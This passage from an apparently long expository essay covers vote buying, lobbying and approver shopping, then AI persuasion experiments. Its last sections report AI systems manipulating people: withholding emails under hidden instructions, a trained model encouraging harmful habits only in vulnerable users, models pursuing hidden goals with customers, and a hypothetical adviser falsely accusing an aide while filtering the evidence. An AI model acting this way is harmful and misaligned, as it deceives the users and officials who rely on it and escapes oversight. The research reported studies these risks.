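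The median member regains importance if the two sides can keep outbidding each other. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2009) presents a model in which only the preferences of members near the median matter when each lobbyist will spend up to what winning is worth. If the lobbyists have fixed budgets instead, every member's preferences can matter.

Buyers may also be unsure how members will vote. Buzard and Saiegh (2016), in *Lobbying and Legislative Uncertainty*, model two lobbyists who know three legislators' preferences only roughly, so a payment makes a favourable vote more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If the legislators are close to neutral on average, the moderate one gets paid first. The friendliest often gets nothing, because that vote is already likely. Both lobbyists may pay at once, which doesn't happen in the corresponding models without uncertainty. In data from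 the US House of Representatives, Buzard and Saiegh find that the most money goes to moderates and to legislators who are neither very predictable nor very unpredictable.

### Dispensable and indispensable members

The order in which a buyer approaches members can matter more than how strongly they object. *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2019) studies a leader who approaches members one at a time and promises payments due only if the proposal comes to a vote. Suppose the proposal needs two votes from three members, A, B (the median) and C, who would lose 2, 3 and 6 points if it passed. The leader would gain 7.

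A member is dispensable if the leader could compensate enough other members to pass the proposal without that member's vote, and indispensable if not. Without C, the leader could compensate A and B for 5 points, which is less than 7, so C is dispensable. Without B, the leader would need 8 points to compensate A and C, which is too many, so B is indispensable. A is also indispensable, because compensating B and C would take 9 points.

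C opposes the proposal most strongly but has the weakest bargaining position, because the proposal will pass whatever C does and refusing would only delay the loss. If a delay of one round makes a loss 1% less painful, C will sell its vote for 0.06 points. The leader then needs one more vote and could get it from either A or B, so A is dispensable too and sells for 0.02. The leader pays 0.08 points in total and nothing to B, the median member. The three members lose 11 points between them when the proposal passes.

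Small changes to the procedure produce quite different results:

| Votes needed | How the leader makes offers | Leader's gain | Who gets paid | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | Promises, one member at a time | 7 | C, then A | 0.08 |
| 2 of 3 | Promises, all at once | 7 | A and B | 5 |
| 2 of 3 | Cash in advance, one member at a time | 4 | A, then C | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | Promises, one member at a time | 12 | A, B and C | 11 |

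When the leader has to make all the offers at once, it can't threaten to go to someone else after a refusal, so it pays the two least opposed members in full, and the median member gets the larger payment. Under unanimity the leader needs every vote, and the holdout gets the largest payment.

The third row shows why paying cash in advance can help the leader. A leader who gains only 4 points couldn't pass the proposal with promises, because A and B would want 5. But once the leader has paid A, that money is gone whatever happens, and the leader would still spend up to 4 on the last vote. B would sell for 3, so C knows the proposal will pass and accepts almost nothing. If members can't see who has refused, there is an equilibrium in which a leader who gains more than 2 points buys B's and C's votes for almost nothing.

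These bargains depend on members caring only about the outcome. If voting yes itself harms a member, for example by angering constituents, the leader has to compensate the member for that harm, even when the member is dispensable. Still, the example shows that a low price is poor evidence that a member hardly minded the outcome.

### How the price depends on the number of votes

*Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2023) assumes that the buyer makes all its offers at once and can't tell members apart. Only the member knows their own loss from the proposal, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to be certain of winning, and the members coordinate on whatever equilibrium is worst for the buyer.

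Suppose the buyer needs two of three votes. If the buyer makes offers to only two members, each could be decisive, so each must receive 1, for a total of 2. Paying all three is cheaper. If members vote yes whenever their loss is below *v*, the chance that exactly one of the other two votes yes is 2*v*(1 − *v*). A member whose loss is *v* therefore has an expected loss of 2*v*²(1 − *v*) from voting yes, which is never more than 8/27. Offering each member slightly more than that wins all three votes for a total of about 8/9.

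Applied to five members, the formulas in the published version, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), give these prices:

| Votes required | Total cost if members vote at the same time | Total cost if members vote in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| 3 of 5 | 1.04 | 1.67 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.64 | 2.50 |
| 5 of 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

When members vote at the same time, requiring five votes instead of four triples what a buyer has to pay. Under unanimity, the buyer has to offer each member as much as the most reluctant member could want. Members discount their losses under any other rule because the proposal may pass or fail regardless of how they vote.

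The buyer makes the same offer to all five members in every row of the table, so the buyer in this model has no particular target. More generally, Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that when members vote at the same time and the rule requires *m* votes, the buyer's cheapest plan is to pay at least 1.5*m* − 1 members, or everyone if the group is smaller than that. The number rises as members' losses become more varied, and it can reach the whole group, however large. A buyer can therefore have a reason to form an oversized coalition even without a rival.

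### Money around close votes in Congress

If lobbyists buy just enough votes to pass bills that would otherwise narrowly fail, narrow wins should be unusually common, and donations should be higher around them. Matter, Roberti and Slotwinski (2019), in *Vote Buying in the US Congress*, looked for both patterns in 12,404 House votes between 1990 and 2014. They compared votes just above and just below the passing mark, and totalled daily campaign donations to representatives from four weeks before each vote to four weeks after.

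| | All years | Election years | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of narrow wins relative to narrow defeats | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Extra daily donations around narrow wins | $194,000 | $285,000 | $54,000 (not significant) |

In election years, the difference in donations appeared from about ten days before the vote until the day after it, and again 15 to 24 days after it. Matter and colleagues interpret the early money as an incentive and the later money as a reward. Both patterns appeared for topics that interest well-organised groups, such as agriculture and energy, but not for topics such as education and civil rights.

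Matter and colleagues also used representatives' past votes to rank them by how likely they were to support each bill. Those near the middle of the ranking received the most money on average, especially when the vote was close. They also received noticeably more than others on bills that looked likely to fail narrowly but then narrowly passed, and this difference was much smaller on bills that everyone could expect to pass. This is probably the best field evidence that money goes to members near the median under majority rule.

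This evidence is still indirect, because nobody can tell which donation was for which bill. Leaders who expect to lose a vote can postpone it, which would make narrow defeats rare without anyone buying votes. Matter and colleagues reply that postponement wouldn't explain the difference in donations. But the bills that party leaders push hardest may be more likely to pass narrowly and more attractive to donors. Moderates may receive more donations because they often hold seats that the other party could win, although that wouldn't easily explain why they stand out more in close votes. The periods in which donations are counted overlap for votes held around the same time, so the same donations count towards several votes. The estimates are therefore probably less certain than the size of the data set suggests.

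*Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian, 2022) avoids some of these problems by comparing two votes on nearly the same question. In 2013, an amendment to cut support for the sugar industry failed 206 to 221. The industry then raised its inflation-adjusted contributions to sitting members by more than half, and a similar amendment failed 137 to 278 in 2018.

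The estimates come from the 93 districts whose vote changed, which removes the effect of district traits that stayed the same. In these districts, the predicted chance of voting for the cuts was about 75% with no sugar money and about 20% with $15,500. The result held when Grier and colleagues counted only money that arrived before the votes, and when they included only the 53 members who had changed their own vote. The estimate doesn't apply to members who would have voted the same way regardless, and the industry may have given more to members it already expected to change sides.

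The industry increased its contributions most in districts with newcomers. In 32 districts, a new member opposed the cuts that their predecessor had supported, and contributions there roughly quadrupled. Contributions to the 47 sitting members who switched in the industry's favour rose by about two thirds. Grier and colleagues suggest that newcomers need the money more and don't have to reverse a recorded vote. The industry therefore seems to have considered how easily members could be swayed as well as how close they were to the middle.

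Uncertainty about how members would vote seems to explain the large margin in 2018 better than Groseclose and Snyder's theory of oversized coalitions, though Grier and colleagues note that the margin fits that theory. The theory relies on a rival who might buy votes back, and the sugar industry barely had one. In 2018 the industry gave House members about $5.2 million, while the three largest US confectionery companies, which would benefit from cheaper sugar, gave about $153,000.

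Other studies have mixed results on whether contributions affect votes. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder surveyed 40 papers in 2003 and found little evidence that they do, but two later reviews disagreed. Grier and colleagues, who cite all three reviews, suggest that studies of one industry's narrow interests tend to find an effect, while studies of business contributions in general tend not to.

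### Aid to temporary members of the UN Security Council

Foreign aid provides a similar test in the UN Security Council, which has five permanent members and ten temporary ones who serve for two years. A substantive resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. It therefore needs four temporary members' votes if all five permanent members vote yes, and five if one permanent member abstains. The United States can block a resolution alone, so it needs the temporary members mainly when it wants to pass one.

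*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid that countries received while on the council with what they received at other times. US aid rose by 59% and UN aid by 8% when a country took a seat. The increase was larger in years with major diplomatic events, when votes should have been worth more. Its timing also closely matched when countries joined and left the council, so it is unlikely that they had simply become more important to the United States for other reasons.

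Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) found that temporary members of the UN Security Council receive more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. In a separate study, they found that temporary members were also more likely to take part in International Monetary Fund lending programmes.

These studies show that a vote on the council has value, but they don't show whether the money goes to the members whose votes decide the outcome. An average increase of 59% could come from a few large payments to undecided governments or moderate payments to nearly every member. A seat also gives a government more contact with US officials, which might raise aid even if nobody asked for a particular vote.

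One case suggests that the United States sometimes wants more votes than it needs. In November 1990, the UN Security Council authorised the use of force against Iraq by twelve votes to two, with China abstaining. Yemen voted no, and the United States soon cut aid to the country sharply. Yemen's vote could not have changed the result, since the resolution had three votes to spare. The United States may have wanted a broad majority for its own sake, or wanted to show other governments that it would punish a no vote.

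### Why lobbyists spend so much time with allies

Studies often find lobbyists meeting with legislators who already agree with them. If lobbyists mainly tried to change the deciding vote, they should spend most of their time with undecided legislators instead. In *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994), Austen-Smith and Wright studied the fight over Robert Bork's 1987 nomination to the US Supreme Court. They argued that groups lobby unfriendly legislators to change their votes, and friendly ones mainly to counteract lobbying by the other side.

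Hojnacki and Kimball (1998), in *Organized Interests and the Decision of Whom to Lobby in Congress*, found little support in their study of congressional committees for the idea that groups lobby allies to counter opposing groups. Groups went to their allies first, whether or not opposing groups had lobbied those legislators. Groups with strong support in a legislator's district were more willing to lobby undecided and opposed legislators as well.

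Lobbyists also meet members of Congress from the opposite political side, and lobbyists for freer trade often approach its strong opponents, according to evidence cited in a later version of Chen and Zápal's paper (2021). Chen and Zápal suggest that some of these opponents may be dispensable and therefore cheap to win over, but the meetings could also be ordinary attempts to persuade someone with new information.

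Lobbyists have at least three other reasons to meet allies. One is access, since a friendly office is more likely to agree to a meeting. Donations can also help a lobbyist get a meeting. In a field experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), an advocacy group asked congressional offices for meetings and told only some of them that the people attending were donors. Members and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often in the offices that were told. Access can explain why a lobbyist meets one person rather than another, but not what the lobbyist hopes to get from a legislator who already agrees.

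Another possibility is that the ally acts as an intermediary, as in the persuasion cascades described earlier. In that case, we would expect lobbyists to choose moderately sceptical allies over enthusiasts, and those allies to then talk to undecided colleagues.

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, propose that lobbyists can get results without changing anyone's mind. Legislators have more goals than time, so lobbyists help those who share their goals by supplying research, political intelligence and staff work. An ally on the right committee can draft an amendment, get a hearing or keep a bill from being dropped unnoticed. On this view, lobbyists do best to help enthusiastic allies, because they will put the most work into the issue.

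Hall and Deardorff's account fits Hojnacki and Kimball's findings well, since members write and amend bills in committees. But the intermediary account predicts many of the same meetings. Telling the two accounts apart would require knowing what the ally did after the meeting. Talking to undecided colleagues would favour the intermediary account, while redrafting the bill would favour Hall and Deardorff's.

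If lobbying mostly supports work on the agenda, the median member may still decide the vote even though most of the lobbying effort goes elsewhere. The basic claim assumes that a proposal already exists and will come to a vote. For a bill that may never leave committee, the committee chair can matter more than anyone who votes later.

### What a list of contacts leaves out

A list of meetings isn't enough to identify the pivotal members, because it doesn't show how a member would have voted without the meeting or how many votes the proposal could have lost and still passed.

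Suppose a lobbyist meets 100 legislators before a vote. Eighty already support the bill, and the other twenty are undecided but would vote no without the meeting. The lobbyist wins over ten of the undecided legislators, so 90 of the 100 vote yes. The meetings changed only ten votes, though the 90 yes votes make the campaign look very successful. If the bill passes with ten or more votes to spare, it would have passed without any of the meetings.

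The decisive member may also be missing from the list because an ally persuaded them or because the lobbyist helped redraft the bill until they could accept it. In Chen and Zápal's example, the leader pays C and A and never has to approach B, but A accepts a very small payment only because the leader could turn to B instead.

Party leaders count likely votes in advance, and a count made before the lobbying began would show who was undecided and how close the vote was likely to be. Drafts of the bill would show whose objections its authors had tried to meet. Even with these records, an undecided member who met a lobbyist and later voted yes might have been persuaded by something else. Researchers would need to compare such members with similar ones the lobbyist hadn't met, but lobbyists don't choose whom to meet at random, which could bias the comparison.

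## Single sign-off and the choice of a lenient approver

Under single sign-off, a persuader may be able to choose who decides, whereas a lobbyist has to work with the legislators voters elected. The persuader could go straight to the reviewer most likely to say yes, or try reviewers in turn until one does. Both are forms of approver shopping, which differs from persuasion because nobody has to change their mind. The persuader just takes the same proposal and evidence to someone else.

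### Repeated attempts

In the five-member example, the persuader only had to meet the most lenient member's standard because all five shared one belief. Real reviewers also make mistakes, so extra attempts can help a persuader even if every reviewer has the same standards. Suppose each of *n* reviewers independently approves a bad proposal with probability *q*. All of them refuse it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so a persuader who can try them all succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 0.1, the persuader's chance of success is 10% with one reviewer, about 41% with five and about 88% with twenty.

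That calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If the same misleading chart fools everyone, or nobody, asking four more people gains nothing and the chance stays at 10%. If the five share one verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, it is about 25%. Shared mistakes therefore limit what a persuader can gain by shopping, but they weaken unanimity. Five independent reviewers would all approve a bad proposal once in 100,000 times, while five who share a verdict half the time would do so 5% of the time. (AI reviewers may share mistakes too, though their verdicts can vary between models and between runs.)

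Reviewers may also differ in leniency. If one approves 30% of bad proposals and the other four approve 5% each, the average is still 10%. A persuader who knows which reviewer is lenient has a 30% chance of approval from a single request, and a 43% chance if it tries all five.

A record of refusals makes later attempts less useful to the persuader, provided reviewers take it into account. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and a reviewer's own check comes out favourable for 80% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones. A favourable check alone makes the reviewer 89% confident that the proposal is good. That falls to 64% if one colleague has already refused, and to 28% if two have. Reviewers with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore refuse from the third attempt on, and those with a threshold of 0.75 from the second. The record has to include requests that the persuader withdrew when a reviewer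 began to object, or it will miss many important attempts.

Random assignment keeps the persuader from choosing its reviewer, so a bad proposal's chance of approval falls to the reviewers' average of 10%, however much they differ. This works only if the first decision is final. If the persuader can resubmit the proposal for a new draw each time, five draws raise the chance to 41%.

| Procedure, with independent checks | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved |
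|---|---|---|
| One reviewer drawn at random, one attempt | 10% | 80% |
| Any one of five, refusals hidden | 41% | Nearly 100% |
| Any one of five, refusals visible, threshold 0.5 | 19% | 96% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

### Accepting too much or too little

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares organisations by these two kinds of error. In a polyarchy, any one unit can accept a project, while in a hierarchy every unit must. A polyarchy therefore accepts more bad projects, and a hierarchy rejects more good ones. Committees that require a set number of votes fall in between, and the paper works out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require.

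With two of the reviewers above, a polyarchy approves 96% of good proposals and 19% of bad ones, while a hierarchy approves 64% and 1%. If half of all proposals are good, the polyarchy does better as long as the harm from approving a bad proposal is less than about 1.8 times the benefit from approving a good one. If only one proposal in ten is good, the harm must be less than a fifth of the benefit for the polyarchy to do better. The mix of proposals may also depend on the rule, since a party that knows a bad proposal has a 41% chance of approval is likely to submit more of them.

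Sah and Stiglitz also consider the effort of evaluation, and saving it is the main attraction of single sign-off. With five reviewers tried in turn, a good proposal needs 1.25 reviews on average. A bad one needs about four, because the persuader tries another reviewer after each refusal. If all five must approve and the first refusal ends the process, a good proposal needs 3.4 reviews on average and a bad one 1.1. Single sign-off therefore saves effort mainly where most proposals are good.

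### The unilateralist's curse

A group can approve too many things even when nobody is trying to influence it. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

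In their model, each of *N* people can act alone, and all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of the action as its true value *V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore determines the outcome. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. When *V* is −1 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, that chance is 16% for one person, about 50% for four and 58% for five. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of several tends to be too high, just as the winning bidder at an auction tends to overpay. Where any one person can block or stop an action, the outcome depends on the lowest estimate, which tends to be too low.

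One remedy is for each person to assume that everyone else has declined, and to ask what the action would be worth in that case. This makes people more cautious, whereas strategic jurors under unanimity assume that everyone else has said yes, which makes them more willing to say yes themselves. In one version of the model, the estimated value needed to justify acting rises from zero for a person alone to 0.54 when two people could act and 1 when four could. The remedy requires some idea of how many others could act, which a reviewer in a large pool may not have.

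A simpler remedy is to let one person decide. Bostrom and colleagues use the arbitrary rule that only the tallest person may act, and find that it does almost as well as the best individual thresholds, without any communication. It works because the tallest person is no more likely than anyone else to be an optimist. The rule replaces single sign-off with a designated approver. It doesn't protect against that person's own mistakes, and a majority vote does better.

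Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their caution about acting alone. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession to argue that acting alone has usually done good. This is a reasonable objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is a weaker objection to limits on approver shopping, because in approver shopping the person who wants the proposal to pass also picks the approver who disagrees with the others.

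### Companies that change auditors

To show that applicants shop for approvers, researchers must establish that approvers differ in leniency and that applicants exploit the difference. They can study both in company audits. A listed company needs an audit firm's opinion on its accounts. An unfavourable opinion, such as a warning that the company may not survive, can make it harder to raise money, and the company can dismiss the firm and hire another.

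Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, studied 18,445 cases in which US companies kept their auditor between 1996 and 1998, and 828 in which they dismissed it. Lennox used each company's finances and previous opinion to predict its chance of an unfavourable opinion from the existing auditor and from a new one. Companies were significantly more likely to dismiss an auditor when a new one was predicted to be more lenient.

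By this method, opinion shopping motivated 142 of the dismissals, or 17%. In those cases, changing auditor cut the predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion by an average of 18 percentage points. In the other dismissals, it raised the chance by nearly 2 points. Earlier US researchers had compared opinions before and after all changes of auditor, found no general improvement, and concluded that shopping was futile.

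The 17% probably overstates how many companies were seeking a more lenient auditor. Lennox classed a dismissal as shopping whenever the model predicted a more lenient successor, which would include some companies that only wanted lower fees. But these companies dismissed their auditors an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the others, which suggests that many were reacting to bad news.

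US companies shopped for lenient auditors even though they had to report each change of auditor promptly and publicly, along with any disagreements or unfavourable opinions from the previous two years. Lennox's study can't show how much more shopping there would have been without these rules. But a public record is likely to deter shopping less when the next approver can disregard it and would gain a paying client.

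Internal objections didn't stop the practice either. In companies that had an audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the audit, the committee approved 37.8% of the dismissals that Lennox classed as shopping and 64.7% of the others. Independent members were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved of shopping.

Later research suggests that opinion shopping depends on how many approvers are available. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* finds it mainly where audit firms compete for clients. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) finds that Chinese companies got more favourable opinions by influencing their audit firm's decision to switch the partner in charge. A rule that specified only the audit firm would not have prevented this.

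Choosing a lenient approver isn't always harmful, since the first approver may have been too strict. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) covers US companies that moved to another office of the same audit firm. Successful shoppers tended to choose offices that gave few false warnings of failure, and the practice was more common among companies at low risk of bankruptcy. But *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion* finds that, among distressed companies, auditors missed more failures at those that had switched auditors to avoid a warning. Approval records alone would not distinguish the two groups, so an overseer would have to check how the approved companies fared later.

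### Credit ratings and courts

Companies that sell bonds can choose which agencies rate the bonds. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* estimates how generous each agency tends to be towards a given company, and finds that new bonds are more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that favour their issuer. The pattern is strongest for bonds with only one rating. Issuers also often delay less favourable ratings until after they have sold the bond. Bonds with inflated ratings are more likely to default. Investors allow for this bias, but a busy manager who sees only that someone has signed may not allow for a lenient approver.

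A rule change in Texas gives unusually direct evidence on random assignment. From 2018, patent holders who sued in the Waco division of a federal court were almost certain to get Judge Alan Albright, its only judge. By 2021, a quarter of all US patent cases were filed there. In July 2022, the court began assigning new patent cases at random among twelve judges. *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) compares filings before and after the change.

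Albright's share of these cases fell from 100% to an average of 11%. New filings fell by about 54 a month, or 71%, relative to other courts. His new patent cases therefore dropped from about 76 a month to two or three. Ganglmair and colleagues found no clear sign that the missing cases had moved to other courts, so perhaps many patent holders thought their claims worth bringing only before Albright. The figures exclude cases related to ones a judge already had, which the court still sent to that judge.

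Random assignment also allowed a fair comparison of the judges, because patent holders no longer chose which judge heard their cases. Albright set trial dates about 162 days earlier than the other judges, though this estimate rests on only 15 cases. Early trials help patent holders, partly because the US patent office often declines to review a patent's validity when a trial will finish first. Defendants before Albright were also less likely to argue that the patent covered something that can't be patented. The published version, *Randomly Albright* (Helmers, Ganglmair and Love, 2026), reports the same two differences and also finds that defendants before him filed fewer requests to pause the case while the patent office reviewed the patent.

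Random assignment can fail if applicants learn to predict it. *Manipulating Random Assignment* studied the trustees who handle consumer bankruptcies in Chicago, Los Angeles and parts of New York. In Chicago and New York, lawyers timed their filings to get or avoid particular trustees. People who filed without a lawyer showed no such pattern.

Kleiner and Hüther found a similar weakness in how courts assign large corporate bankruptcies, according to the Kelley School of Business. They recommend truly random assignment, but warn that it can give one judge several large cases at once, and that busy judges decide differently. They also suggest adding judges, which makes the next assignment harder to predict. Adding reviewers can therefore make it harder to shop for a lenient one when the organisation assigns them, but it makes this easier when the applicant chooses.

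### Software reviewers

Programmers often need only one colleague's approval for a change. *Software Engineering at Google* (2017) says that programmers there could send a change to several reviewers and commit it as soon as one approved, provided that either the author or the first reviewer to respond was an owner of the files. Reviewers do disagree about the same change. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a change that its author abandoned after the reviewers argued for five days without reaching agreement. If one approval had been enough, the reviewer who favoured the change could have let it through.

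There is less evidence that programmers exploit such differences. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that some senior developers accepted each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process". This is an observation from industry, and the paper doesn't count how often it happens. Those developers may also have wanted speed more than leniency.

*Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the choice of reviewer. It covers 66,318 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser. For some changes, the author asked a particular person for a review, while for others the request went to a group and any member could take it. The odds that a change later broke a working feature were 30% lower with group requests. A 25% chance of such a fault after an individual request would correspond to about 19% after a group request.

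The number of reviews doesn't explain the difference, because both kinds of change averaged 1.16 completed reviews. Kucera and colleagues suggest that reviewers who volunteer may suit the task better than those whom authors pick. They also note that teams that rarely use group requests may produce more faults. The study doesn't measure leniency, so it can't show that authors sought lenient reviewers. It does suggest that a large pool of reviewers is less of a problem when they choose their own work than when authors pick them.

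### One accountable approver

One argument for a single approver is that each member of a group may leave the work to the others. Kucera and colleagues cite management research in which people worked faster on tasks assigned to them personally than on tasks from a shared queue, partly because they felt more responsible. At Mozilla, however, group and individual requests took about equally long.

How much this weakness matters depends on how often people read what they sign. Suppose a reviewer who reads a bad proposal approves it 10% of the time, and one who doesn't read it always approves. A single approver who reads everything lets through 10% of bad proposals. If two people must both sign and each independently reads half the time, they let through 30%. To match the single approver, each must read at least 76% of the time. With five required signers, each needs to read only 41% of the time.

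Single sign-off does far worse with the same inattentive people. If each of five reviewers reads half the time and the persuader can try them all, a bad proposal has a 98% chance of approval. The case for one accountable approver therefore holds only if the approver is designated and has the time and knowledge to read the proposal properly. Whether the role should go to the strictest member is a separate question. To keep the persuader from knowing in advance whom to approach, an organisation can pick the approver at random for each proposal, as long as a revised version goes back to the same person.

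## Experiments with AI persuaders and AI committees

The records of lobbying and approver shopping all concern human persuaders. The basic claim applies to an AI persuader only if it can change people's minds, tell lenient members from strict ones, and direct its effort according to the decision rule. Experiments show clearly that AI systems can change minds. The evidence that they can tell people apart is mixed, and the evidence on decision rules is indirect.

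### How far AI systems move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how much further they moved towards the persuader's position than people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

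| Human persuaders | Average effect, in points | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. Even so, none of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in these experiments did better than the AI average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier work by Schoenegger and colleagues that also found AI models more persuasive than people paid to succeed.

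An AI effect of about 13 points is large for one conversation, but it would not win over everyone. Agreement with a policy isn't the same as belief that a project is good, but if the two moved alike, the five members who start at 0.55 would rise to 0.68. That is enough for the median member, whose threshold is 0.6, but not for the members with thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. Members who start at 0.3 would rise to 0.43, which would be enough for only the most lenient.

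The AI's advantage over humans ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points across 49 subgroups, and was statistically significant in 45 of them. It was larger among people who disagreed at the start, partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Of those who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, so initial opposition gave little protection against persuasion. But a holdout may already think a project is probably good and want to be nearly certain, and these experiments don't show how well an AI can raise someone's confidence that far.

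Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were poor at noticing when a persuader had made things up. An overseer who has the time and the project records to check claims is in a better position to notice than a member of the public.

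Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decay offers little protection if members vote the same afternoon the AI tries to persuade them.

A vote is an action, and changes in opinion may be a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations raised the signing of real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but their effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI increased donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Even so, asking overseers for their opinions before and after a briefing might not reveal whose vote had changed.

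### Sceptics who question the answer

A holdout is likely to ask a persuader the most questions. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how GPT-4 responded to questioning in a study where 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used it to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of which asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions. GPT-4 tended to defend its original answer, even when that answer was wrong, and did so more intensely the harder the consultants pushed.

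GPT-4 is an old model, and Walsh describes its replies rather than how often the consultants gave in. Still, the study shows why questioning the persuader is a weak check. The sceptic may hear more arguments for the proposal without learning anything new about whether it is good.

It also makes AI systems that target the pivotal member harder to identify. A system that argues hardest with whoever objects most will focus on the strictest member under every decision rule. Under single sign-off, this would waste effort on someone whose signature the system doesn't need, but under unanimity it looks the same as deliberately trying to win over the holdout. A transcript in which an AI argues mainly with the holdout is therefore weak evidence that the AI has worked out whose vote matters.

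### Advisers with a record of being right

Officials who use AI every day relate to it differently from people in a 14-minute experiment. Suppose an AI adviser has been right many times, including when an official overruled it and regretted doing so. It then falsely claims that a trusted aide is working against the official. Staff reports and letters from voters seem to support the claim, but AI helped write those too. If the official asks for the opposing case, the same adviser chooses what to include. The official might well believe the claim without being gullible, and the adviser wouldn't need to be unusually good at arguing.

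Human technical advisers pose a milder version of this problem. Many exaggerate the dangers in their own field or have political leanings, and officials sometimes trust them too much, but democracies have coped. On this view, AI advisers become far more dangerous only when decision-makers can no longer understand the issues, even with help from advisers who disagree with each other. Calling the problem "persuasion" may also be misleading, since officials would mostly be deferring to a system that knows more than they do.

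The comparison with human advisers is reassuring as long as AI advisers have a similar role. It is less reassuring if one system advises many officials and also summarises the documents they would use to check its advice. Human advisers rarely have that much reach, and the people they advise still do most of the thinking.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems would filter information selectively if told to. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, had six models sort a product manager's email. A hidden instruction discouraged them from passing on messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints. When the instructions also permitted manipulation, four of the models held back important messages on that topic 25 to 72 percentage points more often than they mishandled others. GPT-5.5 showed no such gap, and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never held messages back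 under any instructions.

On a panel, this kind of filtering weakens the protection of unanimity. If all five members rely on the same AI summary, the strictest member still needs a belief of 0.9 to approve, but a misleading summary could bring all five to that level. Five vetoes then offer little more protection against such a summary than the strictest member's veto alone.

### Telling members apart

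*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known early evidence that AI systems can single out susceptible people. The researchers trained a small language model to get positive feedback from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful habits they wanted to continue. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice, the model learned to encourage that 2% and behaved normally with everyone else.

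Nobody had instructed the model to look for vulnerable people, but they were fairly easy to recognise because another AI model had written each user's background and made the vulnerable ones seem gullible or dependent on the therapist. More worryingly, this behaviour would be hard to find. An auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change after the training.

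Later work found similar behaviour without special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant and a hidden goal, such as getting a customer to take a travel voucher instead of a larger refund. Each goal was an option the model wouldn't otherwise have recommended. The customer mentioned a difficulty in one version of the message and said the opposite in another.

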